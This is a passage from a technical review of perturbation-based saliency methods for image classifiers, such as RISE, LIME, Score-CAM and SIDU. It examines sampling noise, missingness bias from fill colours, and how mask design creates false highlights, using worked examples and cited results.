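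One of the failures was a photograph of several goldfish. With half the image covered, at least one fish is nearly always visible, so the score stays high whichever cells are hidden. In the formula, m is large, which adds to the error, and the difference between fish and water is small. Brunke and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, and it fits their finding that when they lowered p to 0.1, so that fewer fish were visible at a time, the maps converged, though only as the number of masks approached 32,768.

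Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 makes each pixel visible in a tenth of the masks instead of half, so the divisor pN is five times smaller. The error therefore falls only if the scores fall enough to compensate, as they apparently did for the goldfish.

Refining the grid from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 increased the average distance between runs for a photograph of Yorkshire terriers but reduced it for one of pugs. In both photographs, the finer grids separated the individual dogs more clearly. Brunke and colleagues found no link between the best grid and the size of the object.

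They also varied p and the grid together for the goldfish, and the settings that converged did not all converge to the same map. This is expected because each pixel's value is an average over the population of masks that p and the grid define. Masks that show a tenth of the image test which parts are enough on their own, while masks that show most of it test which parts still matter when nearly everything else is present. Using more masks removes the sampling noise within one setting but does not show which setting to use.

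### A test on a weather model

An experiment by Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, allows a direct estimate of the share of noise. They adapted RISE to Aurora, a weather forecasting model, to find which parts of the globe influence a forecast for one place. They hid parts of one input, such as temperature, by blending in a smoothed copy. Their masks came from grids of 18 by 36 cells, far finer than the 7 by 7 grids of the original RISE.

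Maps made from two independent sets of 32 masks had an average correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With 1,024 masks in each set, the average correlation was about 0.68.

Random sampling alone can account for the whole rise in correlation between runs, from 0.06 at 32 masks to 0.68 at 1,024. If each map is a fixed pattern plus independent noise whose variance is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of masks, the correlation should be N / (N + k) for some constant k. The correlation at 1,024 masks makes k about 480, and the formula then predicts the observed 0.06 at 32 masks. Under this model, noise made up about 94% of the variance in a map at 32 masks and still about 32% at 1,024. A correlation of 0.95 would take roughly 9,000 masks.

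Those figures apply to a few forecasts and one fine grid, so they should not be transferred to photographs. The method is more general, because two runs of any random-mask method are enough to estimate how much of a map is noise. The runs must be separate, since a run's final map always correlates perfectly with itself, even when another run would give a different map. Koprolin and colleagues also report a "self-correlation" that rose from about 0.30 to 1.00, but this apparently compares partial maps with the final map of the same run.

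Their version of RISE also has no positive floor, and it corrects the counting error. It measures how the score rises and falls with each cell's visibility, after subtracting the average score and the cell's average visibility. For binary masks, this is the same as dividing the cell's summed scores by the actual number of masks in which it was visible, subtracting the average score, and then dividing by the share of masks in which it was hidden. In the two-cell image, with enough masks, the lawn would get 0 and the dog 0.6.

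### Empty masks and irregular masks

Some random masks provide no information because they hide the whole image or nothing at all. For a grid with g cells on each side, Sakowicz gives the chance of this as

p^(g²) + (1 − p)^(g²)

On a 3 by 3 grid with p = 0.1, 38.7% of random masks are empty or full, and the classifier runs on those masks are wasted. An empty mask adds nothing to the map and a full one adds the same amount everywhere, so neither creates a false highlight directly. But they leave fewer useful masks to average out the noise. When Sakowicz replaced them with informative masks, the maps converged faster at first, though the advantage faded as the number of masks grew.

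Empty or full masks cannot explain noise at the usual settings, because the chance of drawing one on a 7 by 7 grid with p = 0.5 is about 4 in 10^15.

Sakowicz's other change replaced the square cells with a Voronoi mesh, which divides the image into irregular polygons by scattering points at random and assigning every pixel to the nearest one. The method, called VRISE, hides a random selection of polygons, blurs their edges and then averages the masks much as RISE does. It uses many different meshes instead of random shifts.

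Irregular cells are used because of a fault that Sakowicz calls "feature slicing". If the border between two cells runs through an object, many masks show only part of it, and the classifier may not recognise that part. In one demonstration, each goldfish in a photograph had its own cell at first. Adding a border through the most prominent fish made a different fish the brightest on the map. More masks would not correct this while the border stayed in place, so the problem is separate from sampling error. Random shifts or many meshes vary where the borders fall.

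On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 8,000 masks and ResNet50, VRISE gained little over RISE. Sakowicz removed pixels in the order given by each map and measured the average class probability as they were removed, which should be low if the map ranks the pixels well. This "deletion" score improved from 0.0988 with RISE to 0.0917 with VRISE. But the brightest pixel was inside a box around the object less often with VRISE (86.0% of cases) than with RISE (87.3%).

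Voronoi masks did not make separate runs agree better. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.9996 for both methods. This seems to contradict Brunke and colleagues, who found most maps unstable with four times as many masks. The results probably differ because structural similarity compares small windows of two images. Blob-like noise is almost flat inside such a window, and a difference of 0.01 between values near 0.5 barely lowers the score unless the maps are rescaled first.

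In Sakowicz's test on 200 images with 4,000 masks per map, RISE maps of single-object photographs had an average similarity of 0.9988 between runs, but the order of the pixels was less stable than this suggests. The maps' deletion scores averaged 0.091 and varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.013. The classifier gives the same output for the same input, so this variation has to come from changes in the maps.

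Averages over a dataset can hide the problem too. Petsiuk and colleagues found that their average pointing accuracy varied little across three runs, and took this as a sign that random masks did little harm. But errors in individual maps largely cancel in an average over thousands of images, and they still affect the map of any single photograph.

### How LIME makes a map

LIME starts by dividing the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, describe what follows. LIME makes a set of altered images, typically 1,000, by hiding a random selection of superpixels and filling each one with its own average colour. It runs the classifier on every altered image. Then it fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible:

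predicted score = constant + v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_d z_d

Here z₁ is 1 if the first superpixel is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and v₁ is its value on the map. The fit minimises the squared prediction errors, with more weight on images with fewer hidden superpixels. It also penalises large values of v, which is known as ridge regularisation.

LIME has an advantage over RISE because it estimates all the superpixels together. In the run of four masks from the two-cell image, RISE gave the lawn 0.9 instead of 0.5. A linear fit to the same four scores, without weights or a penalty, gives exactly 0 for the lawn and 0.6 for the dog. The fit attributes the changes in the score to the dog, whereas in RISE they add noise to the lawn's value.

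The fit is exact only because the invented classifier follows a linear rule. A real classifier may recognise a dog only when both its head and body are visible, or whenever either one is. The linear formula cannot represent this, and whatever it leaves unexplained becomes noise in the estimates. The resulting false highlights fill whole superpixels, so they can have crisp outlines that follow real edges in the photograph.

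### How unstable is LIME?

The published evidence is mixed. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME twice on one image, with 16,384 samples each time. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical selections.

Lindl and colleagues found much better agreement between runs of an ordinary version of LIME. They explained each of 100 ImageNet photographs ten times, keeping the superpixels fixed and changing only the random samples. Agreement on the ranking of the ten most important superpixels averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score covers only the strongest superpixels, whose order should be the easiest to reproduce, so weak false highlights in the background could change from run to run without affecting it.

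Different weights may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Tan and colleagues blame LIME's instability on the weighting. In their formula, with 20 superpixels and the usual setting for photographs, an image with half of them hidden gets a weight of about 10^−70. Nearly all random samples hide about half, so the data have almost no effect on the fit. The penalty then pushes every value towards zero, and the remaining differences are largely random.

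The extreme weights depend on how LIME measures the distance between an altered image and the original. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) describes a weight based on the angle between the two lists of visible superpixels. With the same setting, this gives an image with half its superpixels hidden a weight of about 0.25, so extreme weights cannot explain the scatter in every version of LIME.

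Tan and colleagues address this by building the weights into the sampling, so that images close to the original come up more often. They prove that one version converges to the same answer as LIME with far fewer samples. But a stable answer can still be uninformative, because at the usual kernel width this version would hide any given superpixel only about once in nine million samples. With 20 superpixels, it would take about 440,000 samples on average to hide even one. The kernel has to be wider before the method can learn much.

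### More superpixels, less contrast

Rashid and colleagues identified a problem that occurs even without extreme weights. If LIME hides each superpixel with probability one half, the share hidden varies less from mask to mask when the image has more superpixels. Its standard deviation is about 7 percentage points with 50 superpixels but only 3.5 with 200. For some photographs, every altered image then gets nearly the same low score, so the linear fit has very little variation from which to estimate each superpixel's effect.

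Their example is a photograph of a hyena that the classifier recognises with a probability of 99.46%. With 50 superpixels, the map picked out some regions clearly. At 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, the values became smaller and more alike, and the map grew more confused. Finer superpixels follow an object's outline more closely, but they also reduce the map's contrast, which makes it harder to distinguish from noise, much as a fine grid does in RISE.

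One proposed solution is stratified sampling. For each altered image, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and keeps each superpixel with that probability, so the samples range from almost intact to almost empty. In tests on 150 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 samples per map, the scores covered a wider range and the values on the maps varied more.

Larger differences between values do not prove that a map is better, because noise also increases them. When only five of 50 superpixels are hidden, the method's correction for its uneven sampling multiplies the image's weight by about one ten-millionth, so much of the extra range contributes little to the final fit. However, the linear formula fit the new samples better on average, and the hyena map kept highlighting the same area as the number of superpixels changed. The hyena result is more convincing, because random noise would not be expected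 to stay in the same place.

### Stabilised versions

*SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) examines two ways LIME's maps change between runs. A superpixel can move up or down the ranking, or its value can switch between positive and negative. A switch in sign changes the map's meaning, because the same region appears to support the class in one run and oppose it in the next.

SLICE removes superpixels whose estimated effect has an unstable sign and hides the others with an adaptive amount of Gaussian blur. *Reproducibility Study of ’SLICE’* confirmed on three photograph collections that SLICE gives more consistent results than LIME. Some of that improvement follows from the design, since removing the least stable superpixels makes the remaining ones agree better. A superpixel with a small true effect may also change sign often, so the method can discard weak evidence that the classifier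 uses.

More realistic replacements for the hidden regions can make the results less stable. Lindl and colleagues also tested two versions of LIME that fill the gaps with generated content, and agreement between runs was 0.852 for one and 0.723 for the other, compared with 0.889 for ordinary LIME. One reason they suggest is that the generated content depends on what else is hidden at the same time. A superpixel filled with its average colour looks the same in every sample, while a generated patch can change between samples, which adds variation.

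## How do altered images lead the classifier to produce false highlights?

With unlimited masks, two runs of RISE or LIME on the same photograph would produce the same map, but it could still contain false highlights caused by the altered images. A grey square, black patch or blur is itself part of the classifier's input, so the class score may change because of the filling rather than what it covers. A further problem with methods that search for the best mask is that they often find patterns that confuse the classifier.

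### How the filling changes the score

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as a freight car with probability 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowered this to 0.391. When LIME greyed out patches of the background and left the car in view, the probability fell to 0.003. Judged by these drops alone, the background would seem more important than the car.

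Sliding a grey square across a photograph of a nail had a similar effect. The classifier's probability began to fall while the square was still well away from the nail, so the map showed a large blob around it.

False highlights appear when the filling disturbs the classifier more in some places than in others. A grey square contrasts more with snow than with a road, for example, so covering snow may lower the score more even if the classifier uses neither. If the filling lowered the score equally everywhere, it would add the same amount to every pixel and create no highlight.

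Changing the colour that replaces masked pixels can move these highlights. Brunke and colleagues made RISE maps with black, mid-grey and white baselines, with the average colour that the network's preprocessing subtracts, and with a strongly blurred copy of the photograph. They used 16,384 masks per map and kept only photographs whose maps agreed between runs, so random scatter is unlikely to have caused the differences. In one photograph, the number of highlighted people depended on the baseline. In another, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one baseline and its feet with another. They show only four such photographs, too few to tell how common these changes are.

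Researchers often look for a neutral baseline, one that gives the class a score near zero. Brunke and colleagues point out that even an input of all zeros activates ResNet-50, because its layers add constants. They chose a blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels because they expected it to bring the class probability close to zero. But when Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photographs with the same setting, the average probability was still 0.32. Even a blur this strong can therefore leave evidence the classifier can use, which makes the blurred region look less important than it is.

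Deletion scores cannot show which baseline is best, because calculating them also requires a baseline to replace the removed pixels. Brunke and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a flamingo, switching between the blur and average-colour baselines changed whether RISE or Grad-CAM scored better.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for errors that arise when a classifier responds to the filling as if it were part of the scene. They blacked out 16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When they hid a random half of each photograph, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph full of black squares slightly resembles.

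The network changed its answer quickly even when the least relevant squares were hidden first, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main cause of these changes. Once a quarter of the image was hidden, the network's new answers had little to do with its original ones.

Grey filling has a similar effect. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 altered images that LIME made from 200 photographs. For about 20.5% of them, the classifier's top prediction was one of three classes out of 1,000: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a fungus.

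Jain and colleagues tested how this affects maps by running LIME with eight fill colours and comparing the top-ranked squares for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the selections agreed only slightly more than random selections would.

They then blacked out the top-ranked squares from four maps and counted how often ResNet-50's prediction changed. One map explained ResNet-50 itself, one a copy trained from a different random start, and one a network of another type. The fourth was random. The prediction changed at roughly the same rate for all four. The maps may have been uninformative, or the black squares may have changed the prediction wherever they were placed. Jain and colleagues favour the second explanation.

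### Vision transformers can leave patches out

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so a researcher who hides part of an image has to fill the gap with something. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. It can process any number of tokens, so the researcher can drop the hidden patches without replacing them.

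Jain and colleagues tested a small vision transformer, ViT-S, on images with parts removed. Its predictions stayed spread across the classes, and they often didn't change even when large parts of the image were missing. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually close in meaning to the original, as in one example where it changed from flatworm to sea slug.

ViT-S's LIME maps also agreed perfectly across filling colours, but only because dropping patches involves no colour. The test with four maps gives better evidence. Hiding the squares from ViT-S's own map changed the model's answer fastest, while hiding those from the random map or the one made for ResNet-50 had little effect.

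Dropping tokens may not remove every clue, because the positions of the remaining tokens still show the outline of the gap. A classifier could in principle recognise a missing bird from that outline.

A transformer loses this protection if the researcher blacks out patches instead of dropping them. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the model classified the scan as "healthy".

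They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier gives each answer before and after the alteration:

bias = Σ q(k) · log(q(k) / p(k))

Here p(k) is the share of intact images that the classifier assigns to class k, and q(k) is the share of altered images that it assigns to that class. The bias is zero when the shares are equal. If the classifier labels half of the intact scans "tumor" but only a tenth of the altered ones, the bias is 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

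This measure can miss errors, because the shares stay the same if equal numbers of scans switch in each direction. It can also count a sensible change as bias, since "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the patches hide the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by also testing masks that avoid the central patches, where tumours are most likely, and they still found the shift towards "healthy".

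### Adapting the classifier to altered images

Another remedy is to train the classifier on images with missing parts. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the squares blacked out, its predictions became much more stable, and its LIME map outperformed the other three. However, the map now explains the retrained network, which may use different evidence from the original.

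In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train a classifier together with a second network that generates its masks. They fill the hidden regions with noise with the same average and spread as the image's pixels, to keep the altered image closer to the original. The classifier's accuracy stayed close to an ordinary classifier's on five tasks.

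Training the two networks together creates a new risk, however. The mask-drawing network could learn to draw one shape for cats and another for dogs, and the classifier could learn to use the shape to identify the animal. The classifier would then get the right answer from the visible pixels partly because of the mask's shape.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the list of raw class scores z and computes

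corrected scores = Wz + b

where W is a table of weights and b adds a constant to each class. They fit both so that the corrected answer on an altered image matches the original answer on the intact one. Separate corrections for different amounts of hidden image reduced the bias further. In tests on brain scans, LIME and SHAP maps made with corrected scores were better at picking out parts that could sustain the original prediction on their own.

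The correction can help even when it only adds constants to the class scores. If black patches raise the "healthy" score so much that the probability of "tumor" is near zero in every sample, LIME has almost no variation to fit. Lowering the "healthy" score brings the probability of "tumor" back into a range where it changes with the visible parts of the image.

The training target introduces its own bias because it stays the same even when the patches hide the tumour. The correction may therefore learn to favour "tumor" when the evidence is hidden, which would weaken a correct highlight. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the correction would also need 1,001,000 parameters in W and b, so Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler W when there are many classes.

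### When an optimiser chooses the mask

A random mask confuses the classifier only by accident, while an optimiser keeps any change that lowers the score, whether it removes evidence or creates confusion. The simplest version of Fong and Vedaldi's method looks for the mask m that minimises

λ · Σ(1 − m) + f(perturbed image)

The sum measures how much of the image the mask deletes, λ sets the penalty for deletion, and f is the probability of the class.

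On a photograph of a maypole, with a constant colour as the baseline, the optimiser left the pole in place and drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. These marks lowered the class probability, so the mask met the objective. On a photograph of a cup, the optimiser drew swirls along the rim. Such marks are noise artefacts that exploit a weakness in the network. They are more likely with constant colours or random noise than with blur, because those baselines allow sharp contrasts.

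Fong and Vedaldi's full objective makes such patterns harder to create:

λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|^β + average of f over small shifts

The first term again penalises deletion. The second, called total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, written ∇m. The third is the class probability averaged over small shifts between the image and the mask.

The optimiser also has only 784 values to adjust instead of 50,176, because it works on a mask of 28 by 28 cells. The method enlarges this mask to 224 by 224 pixels and blurs it, so the mask can no longer contain fine lines or hard edges.

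The published settings show why total variation suppresses scattered spots. With λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3, and with both penalties computed on the small grid, fully deleted cells away from the edge would cost roughly the following:

| Deleted cells | Price of deletion | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated cell | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| A block of 5 by 5 cells | 0.0025 | 0.20 |
| 25 isolated cells | 0.0025 | 1.00 |

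A probability can fall by at most 1, so 25 strong isolated spots would add more to the total variation penalty than they could take off the probability. But because β is 3, the penalty cubes each difference, so faint speckle can survive. An isolated cell with only a tenth of its content deleted adds about 0.00004 to the penalty, a thousandth of what a fully deleted cell adds.

Shifts of up to three pixels reduce the influence of patterns that depend on exact alignment. If a pattern lowers the probability by 0.4 in one of four positions and has no effect in the other three, it lowers the average by only 0.1. Hiding a dog's face lowers the probability in all four positions, so its effect remains after averaging.

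Fong and Vedaldi checked whether their masks marked real evidence by smoothing them, turning them into simple binary shapes and using the shapes to replace parts of 5,000 photographs with a constant value, noise or blur. The class probability fell quickly with all three, although the optimiser had used only blur. This suggests that the main highlighted regions contain real evidence, but it doesn't show the same for any small spots around them, because the smoothing would have removed those before the test.

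The method may also favour the middle of the image, because its search starts from a circle there. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the penalties left very small objects without a clear highlight.

### Fixing the area in advance

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the earlier objective for adding three quantities that have no common unit. Different values of λ₁ and λ₂ produce different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them.

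Their alternative fixes the visible area first. For a chosen share of the image, it searches smooth masks of that area for the one that gives the highest raw class score when the rest of the image is blurred. It repeats this for areas from 5% to 80% and picks the smallest one whose score reaches a chosen level, usually the score of the intact photograph. They call the result an extremal perturbation.

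The method fixes the mask's area by sorting all the mask values and penalising any difference from a list of zeros followed by ones, in the proportions that area requires. This also pushes the mask towards binary values. To keep the mask smooth, the method spreads each value over its neighbours and takes the highest result at each pixel. An isolated 1 keeps its full strength and gains a gradual edge, whereas ordinary blurring would weaken it by averaging it with the zeros around it.

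The pointing game checks whether a map's brightest point lies on the object. On the Pascal VOC photographs with the network VGG16, extremal perturbations scored 88.0%, RISE 86.9% and Grad-CAM 86.6%. With ResNet-50, extremal perturbations scored 88.9% and Grad-CAM 90.4%. The differences are modest, and because the test checks only the brightest point, it gives little information about scattered spots elsewhere.

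Fixing the mask's area can also create false highlights. If the object fills 3% of the photograph and the mask has to show 20%, most of the visible area must be background. Searching for the smallest sufficient area reduces this problem, but even 5% of a 224-pixel image is equal in area to a square about 50 pixels wide.

The search can also make a small region look more sufficient than it is. In a photograph of a porcupine, showing about 15% of the image gave a higher score than showing all of it. The rest of the image may have lowered the score, or the optimiser may have found a mask whose shape raised it.

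### Limiting changes inside the network

In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) search for a small change to the pixels that changes the classifier's output to another class, rather than using a deletion mask. The map shows where the pixels changed most. Without further limits, such a search usually produces an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change spread over much of the image that people cannot see. This can change the output partly because the layers of a deep network can amplify small changes.

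Elliott and colleagues add a penalty on this amplification. For an original image x and a changed image x′, they minimise

(margin(x′) − T)² + λ′ · Σ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖²

The margin is the score for the original class minus the highest score for any other class, and T is a negative target, so the first term favours images that the classifier assigns to a different class. The last term keeps the pixel changes small. The middle term is the perceptual loss, where C_l is the output of layer l of the network. It penalises changes that grow as they pass through the layers, so using them in the search now increases the loss.

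With this term, the changes became more concentrated on the object. The pointing-game score on Pascal VOC rose from 81.2% to 85.1%, and from 62.9% to 69.0% on the harder photographs. The insertion test restores a blurred photograph's pixels in the order the map ranks them, and a higher score is better. Without smoothing of the map, the insertion score rose from 0.42 to 0.54. The deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.10 to 0.07.

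Some highlights remained outside the object, such as on children near a tricycle and people in front of a mountain. These may be artefacts, or the classifier may actually use the background. The changes to the images are also still invisible to people, so the method limits adversarial effects but does not rule them out. Unlike RISE and LIME, it requires access to the network's layers.

### Filling gaps with generated content

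Agarwal and Nguyen tried to make the altered images look ordinary by replacing grey or blurred fillings with content from DeepFill, a generative model that completes missing parts of photographs. They left the rest of each method unchanged. They tested sliding squares, LIME and MP2, their own simplified optimiser, which deletes a few cells at a time until the class probability reaches chance. Each table entry gives the result with the original filling, then with generated content, and lower is better in both columns.

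| Method | Localisation error on ImageNet | Deletion score on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9% / 38.95% | 0.200 / 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% / 26.55% | 0.136 / 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% / 24.03% | 0.153 / 0.131 |

The localisation error relies on hand-drawn boxes, so the deletion scores are better evidence. The deletion test fills the removed pixels with a constant colour, so maps made with generated content have no obvious advantage.

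The most direct evidence about false highlights comes from a test on 1,000 photographs in which a 53-pixel square was slid over the area outside the object's box. The class probability changed by 0.09 on average when the square was filled with grey and by 0.04 when it was filled with generated content. The grey filling therefore probably caused much of the highlighting outside the object. But the generator may also have restored useful background, so the 0.05 difference may not all be error caused by the grey filling.

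Generated content can also restore the object. When the square covered part of the freight car, DeepFill completed the car, and the probability fell less than it had with a grey fill. A map made this way could miss an important part of an object because the generator can easily guess what belongs there.

DeepFill did worse at the opposite task. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept a bird and used DeepFill to fill in everything else, it added feathers and beaks to the background. They blame this for the weaker results of FIDO-CA, an earlier method that uses DeepFill to look for the smallest region that preserves the class score. They therefore recommend using the generator to remove objects rather than to generate their surroundings.

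Removal was not perfect either. After the whole bird was filled in in 1,000 photographs, another network still named the species correctly in 8.9% of them, compared with 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after greying out and 4.4% after adding random noise. The network may have used the background in some cases and the bird's outline in others, where the filling left it visible. Noise gave the lowest accuracy although it looked much less realistic. It may have disrupted the classifier as well as removing evidence, so low accuracy alone does not show that a method removes evidence cleanly.

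Agarwal and Nguyen found that generated content made LIME's maps more consistent between random runs, but Lindl and colleagues found that it made them less consistent. The results may differ partly because the two studies used different versions of ordinary LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen's version greyed out the hidden superpixels, while Lindl and colleagues filled each one with its own average colour, which probably disturbs the classifier less. Even in Agarwal and Nguyen's tests, ordinary LIME was more consistent on many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

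### Marking down images that look abnormal

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, object that generated images may still be out-of-distribution, and that the map then depends partly on what the generator invented. Their method, RISE+, keeps the usual masks but multiplies each class score by an "inlier score" s between 0 and 1, which estimates how normal the altered image looks:

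map = Σ (class probability × s × mask)

A separate network computes s from the image's similarity to the class it most resembles. The intact photograph gets 1, an all-grey image gets 0, and the other images usually fall in between.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ordinary deletion score improved only from 0.116 to 0.113, and pointing accuracy rose from 95.8% to 97.0%. On Pascal VOC, the deletion score worsened from 0.187 to 0.212. Qiu and colleagues also report a corrected deletion score that is about 31% better for RISE+ on the same photographs, but it is not an independent check because it uses the same inlier score that RISE+ uses.

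The gains were much larger for the roughly 7.4% of photographs where ordinary RISE gave almost the same map whatever the image showed. This happens when the class probability barely changes from mask to mask, for example because the object fills the picture. On these photographs, pointing accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet rose from 79.4% to 95.2%.

This improvement may have little to do with the classifier. If the classifier's probability is 0.9 under every mask, the shape of the map depends only on differences in s, which comes from another network. Because s is higher for images that resemble some known class, the map will tend to highlight a recognisable object whether or not the classifier depends on it.

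The same correction can create false highlights in sliding occlusion. Qiu and colleagues multiply the covered image's probability by its inlier score, s, before subtracting the result from the original probability. In the invented dog photograph, covering the centre-right cell lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.79, a drop of 0.01. If the covered image had an inlier score of 0.9, the corrected drop would be 0.80 − 0.9 × 0.79, or about 0.09. In their tests on Pascal VOC with ResNet-50, the correction lowered occlusion's pointing accuracy from 85.5% to 80.7%.

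In a user study, 39 people judged the RISE+ maps clearly better than the RISE maps. They saw ten photographs, chosen from those where the two maps visibly differed, and judged how good each explanation seemed. Their answers cannot show whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the classifier, and they could have approved just as much of a map that mostly reflected the second network.

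## What changes when the masks are binary rather than graded?

Some perturbation methods take their masks from the classifier itself instead of drawing them at random or searching for them. A convolutional network produces hundreds or thousands of feature maps, which are small grids showing how strongly each learned feature responds at each place in the image. These maps usually contain weak responses outside the object. Score-CAM keeps these responses as faint parts of a graded mask, while SIDU turns every value into a zero or a one.

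### Graded masks in Score-CAM

Score-CAM usually takes its masks from the last convolutional layer. For an image x, a blank baseline image b and feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, Wang and colleagues use these steps:

1. Enlarge each feature map Aₖ to the size of the image and apply min-max normalisation to get a mask Hₖ.
2. Multiply the image by the mask, run the classifier, and record how far the class score f rises above its value for the baseline: gₖ = f(x · Hₖ) − f(b).
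3. Convert these gains into weights that add up to one: wₖ = exp gₖ / Σ exp gⱼ.
4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero: map = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ).

The final sum uses the original feature maps, not the normalised masks. Suppose two feature maps have the same shape, but one peaks at 0.02 and the other at 20. Normalisation turns them into identical masks, so they get the same weight, but the first adds only a thousandth as much to the finished map.

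The third step lets background into the map because an exponential is never zero, so every mask gets a positive weight. If three masks have gains of 2, 0 and −2, their weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.016. The third mask lowered the score below that of a blank image, but its feature map still adds to the highlights.

How much this matters depends on whether f is the raw class score or a probability. The published algorithm uses the raw score, although the same paper recommends probabilities. With probabilities in the formula above, two gains could differ by at most 1, so no weight could be more than about 2.7 times another. The finished map would then be close to a plain average of all the feature maps, whichever class it was meant to explain.

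### Binary masks in SIDU

SIDU, short for "similarity difference and uniqueness", first appeared in Muddamsetty, Jahromi and Moeslund (2020), in *SIDU*. The fuller description by Muddamsetty and colleagues has these steps:

1. Set each value of a feature map to 1 if it is above 0.5 and otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the result smoothly, as in RISE, to get a mask Mᵢ.
3. Multiply the image by the mask and record the probabilities of all classes as a list, pᵢ.
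4. Compute the similarity to the list p for the intact image: SDᵢ = exp(−‖p − pᵢ‖ / 2σ²), where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.
5. Compute the uniqueness, which is the total distance from the lists for all the other masks: Uᵢ = Σ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖.
6. Average the N masks, weighting each by the product of the two: map = (1/N) Σ SDᵢ · Uᵢ · Mᵢ.

The uniqueness term is meant to suppress false regions, but it can also strengthen them. Suppose 90 of 100 masks leave the probabilities unchanged, while the other 10 all produce the same wrong answer, at a distance of 1 from the original. Each of the 90 has a uniqueness of 10, and each of the 10 has a uniqueness of 90. With σ = 0.5, each of the 10 has a similarity of about 0.14 and so a weight of about 12, compared with 10 for each of the 90. With σ = 0.25, the weight of each of the 10 falls to about 0.03. Rare failures can therefore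 get more weight than masks that preserve the answer, or almost none, depending on σ.

SIDU also has no target class, since it compares whole lists of probabilities. In *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data*, Bayer, Münch and Arens (2021) suggest that this is why SIDU produced large, diffuse maps when they applied it to an object detector for driving scenes. The maps seemed to highlight random areas, while RISE's maps usually had a single focus around the object in question. Some of SIDU's extra highlights may have marked evidence for other objects that the detector had found.

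### One feature map, three masks

Return to the invented photograph with a dog in the centre cell and the one below it. Suppose one of the network's feature maps has these values:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Centre | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Bottom | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, so min-max normalisation changes nothing. Ignoring the blurred edges that come from enlarging, the three choices of mask have these effects:

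| Mask | Background the classifier receives | Background's share of the mask's total |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | One cell at 30% strength, three at 10% | 27% |
| 1 wherever the value is above zero | Four cells at full strength | 67% |
| 1 wherever the value is above half the maximum | None | 0% |

If the method builds its map by adding up weighted masks, as SIDU does, the threshold changes both the weight w, because the classifier receives a different image, and the mask that w multiplies. The top-right cell contributes 0.3w with the graded mask, w with the threshold at zero, and nothing with the threshold at half the maximum. The dog's centre cell contributes w in all three cases, so a threshold at zero makes the weak background response count as much as the strongest response to the dog.

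A method could also use a binary mask to find the weight and then add the original feature map, as Score-CAM does in its last step. Changing the threshold would then change only the weight, and the background's share of that feature map would stay at 27%.

A value of 0.3 in a graded mask can leave the classifier with much more than 30% of the evidence, because the patch's edges and texture are still there at lower contrast and the network may recognise them almost as well as before. Even the strictest mask lets some background through once the method enlarges it. With cells 32 pixels wide, the mask fades from 1 to 0 between the centres of neighbouring cells, so it extends about 16 pixels into the background.

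A threshold at half the maximum can remove both noise and weak responses to features the classifier uses, because the strength of a response shows how clearly a feature is present, not how much the class score depends on it. If the top-right cell contains a lead that the classifier uses, the threshold hides it from both the classifier and the map, unless another feature map responds to it more strongly.

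SIDU's formula applies a threshold of 0.5 to the responses without rescaling them first. That threshold is half the maximum here only because the map peaks at 1. In a feature map that peaks at 20, it would be 2.5% of the maximum, so almost any active cell would pass.

### Does the threshold affect the finished heatmap?

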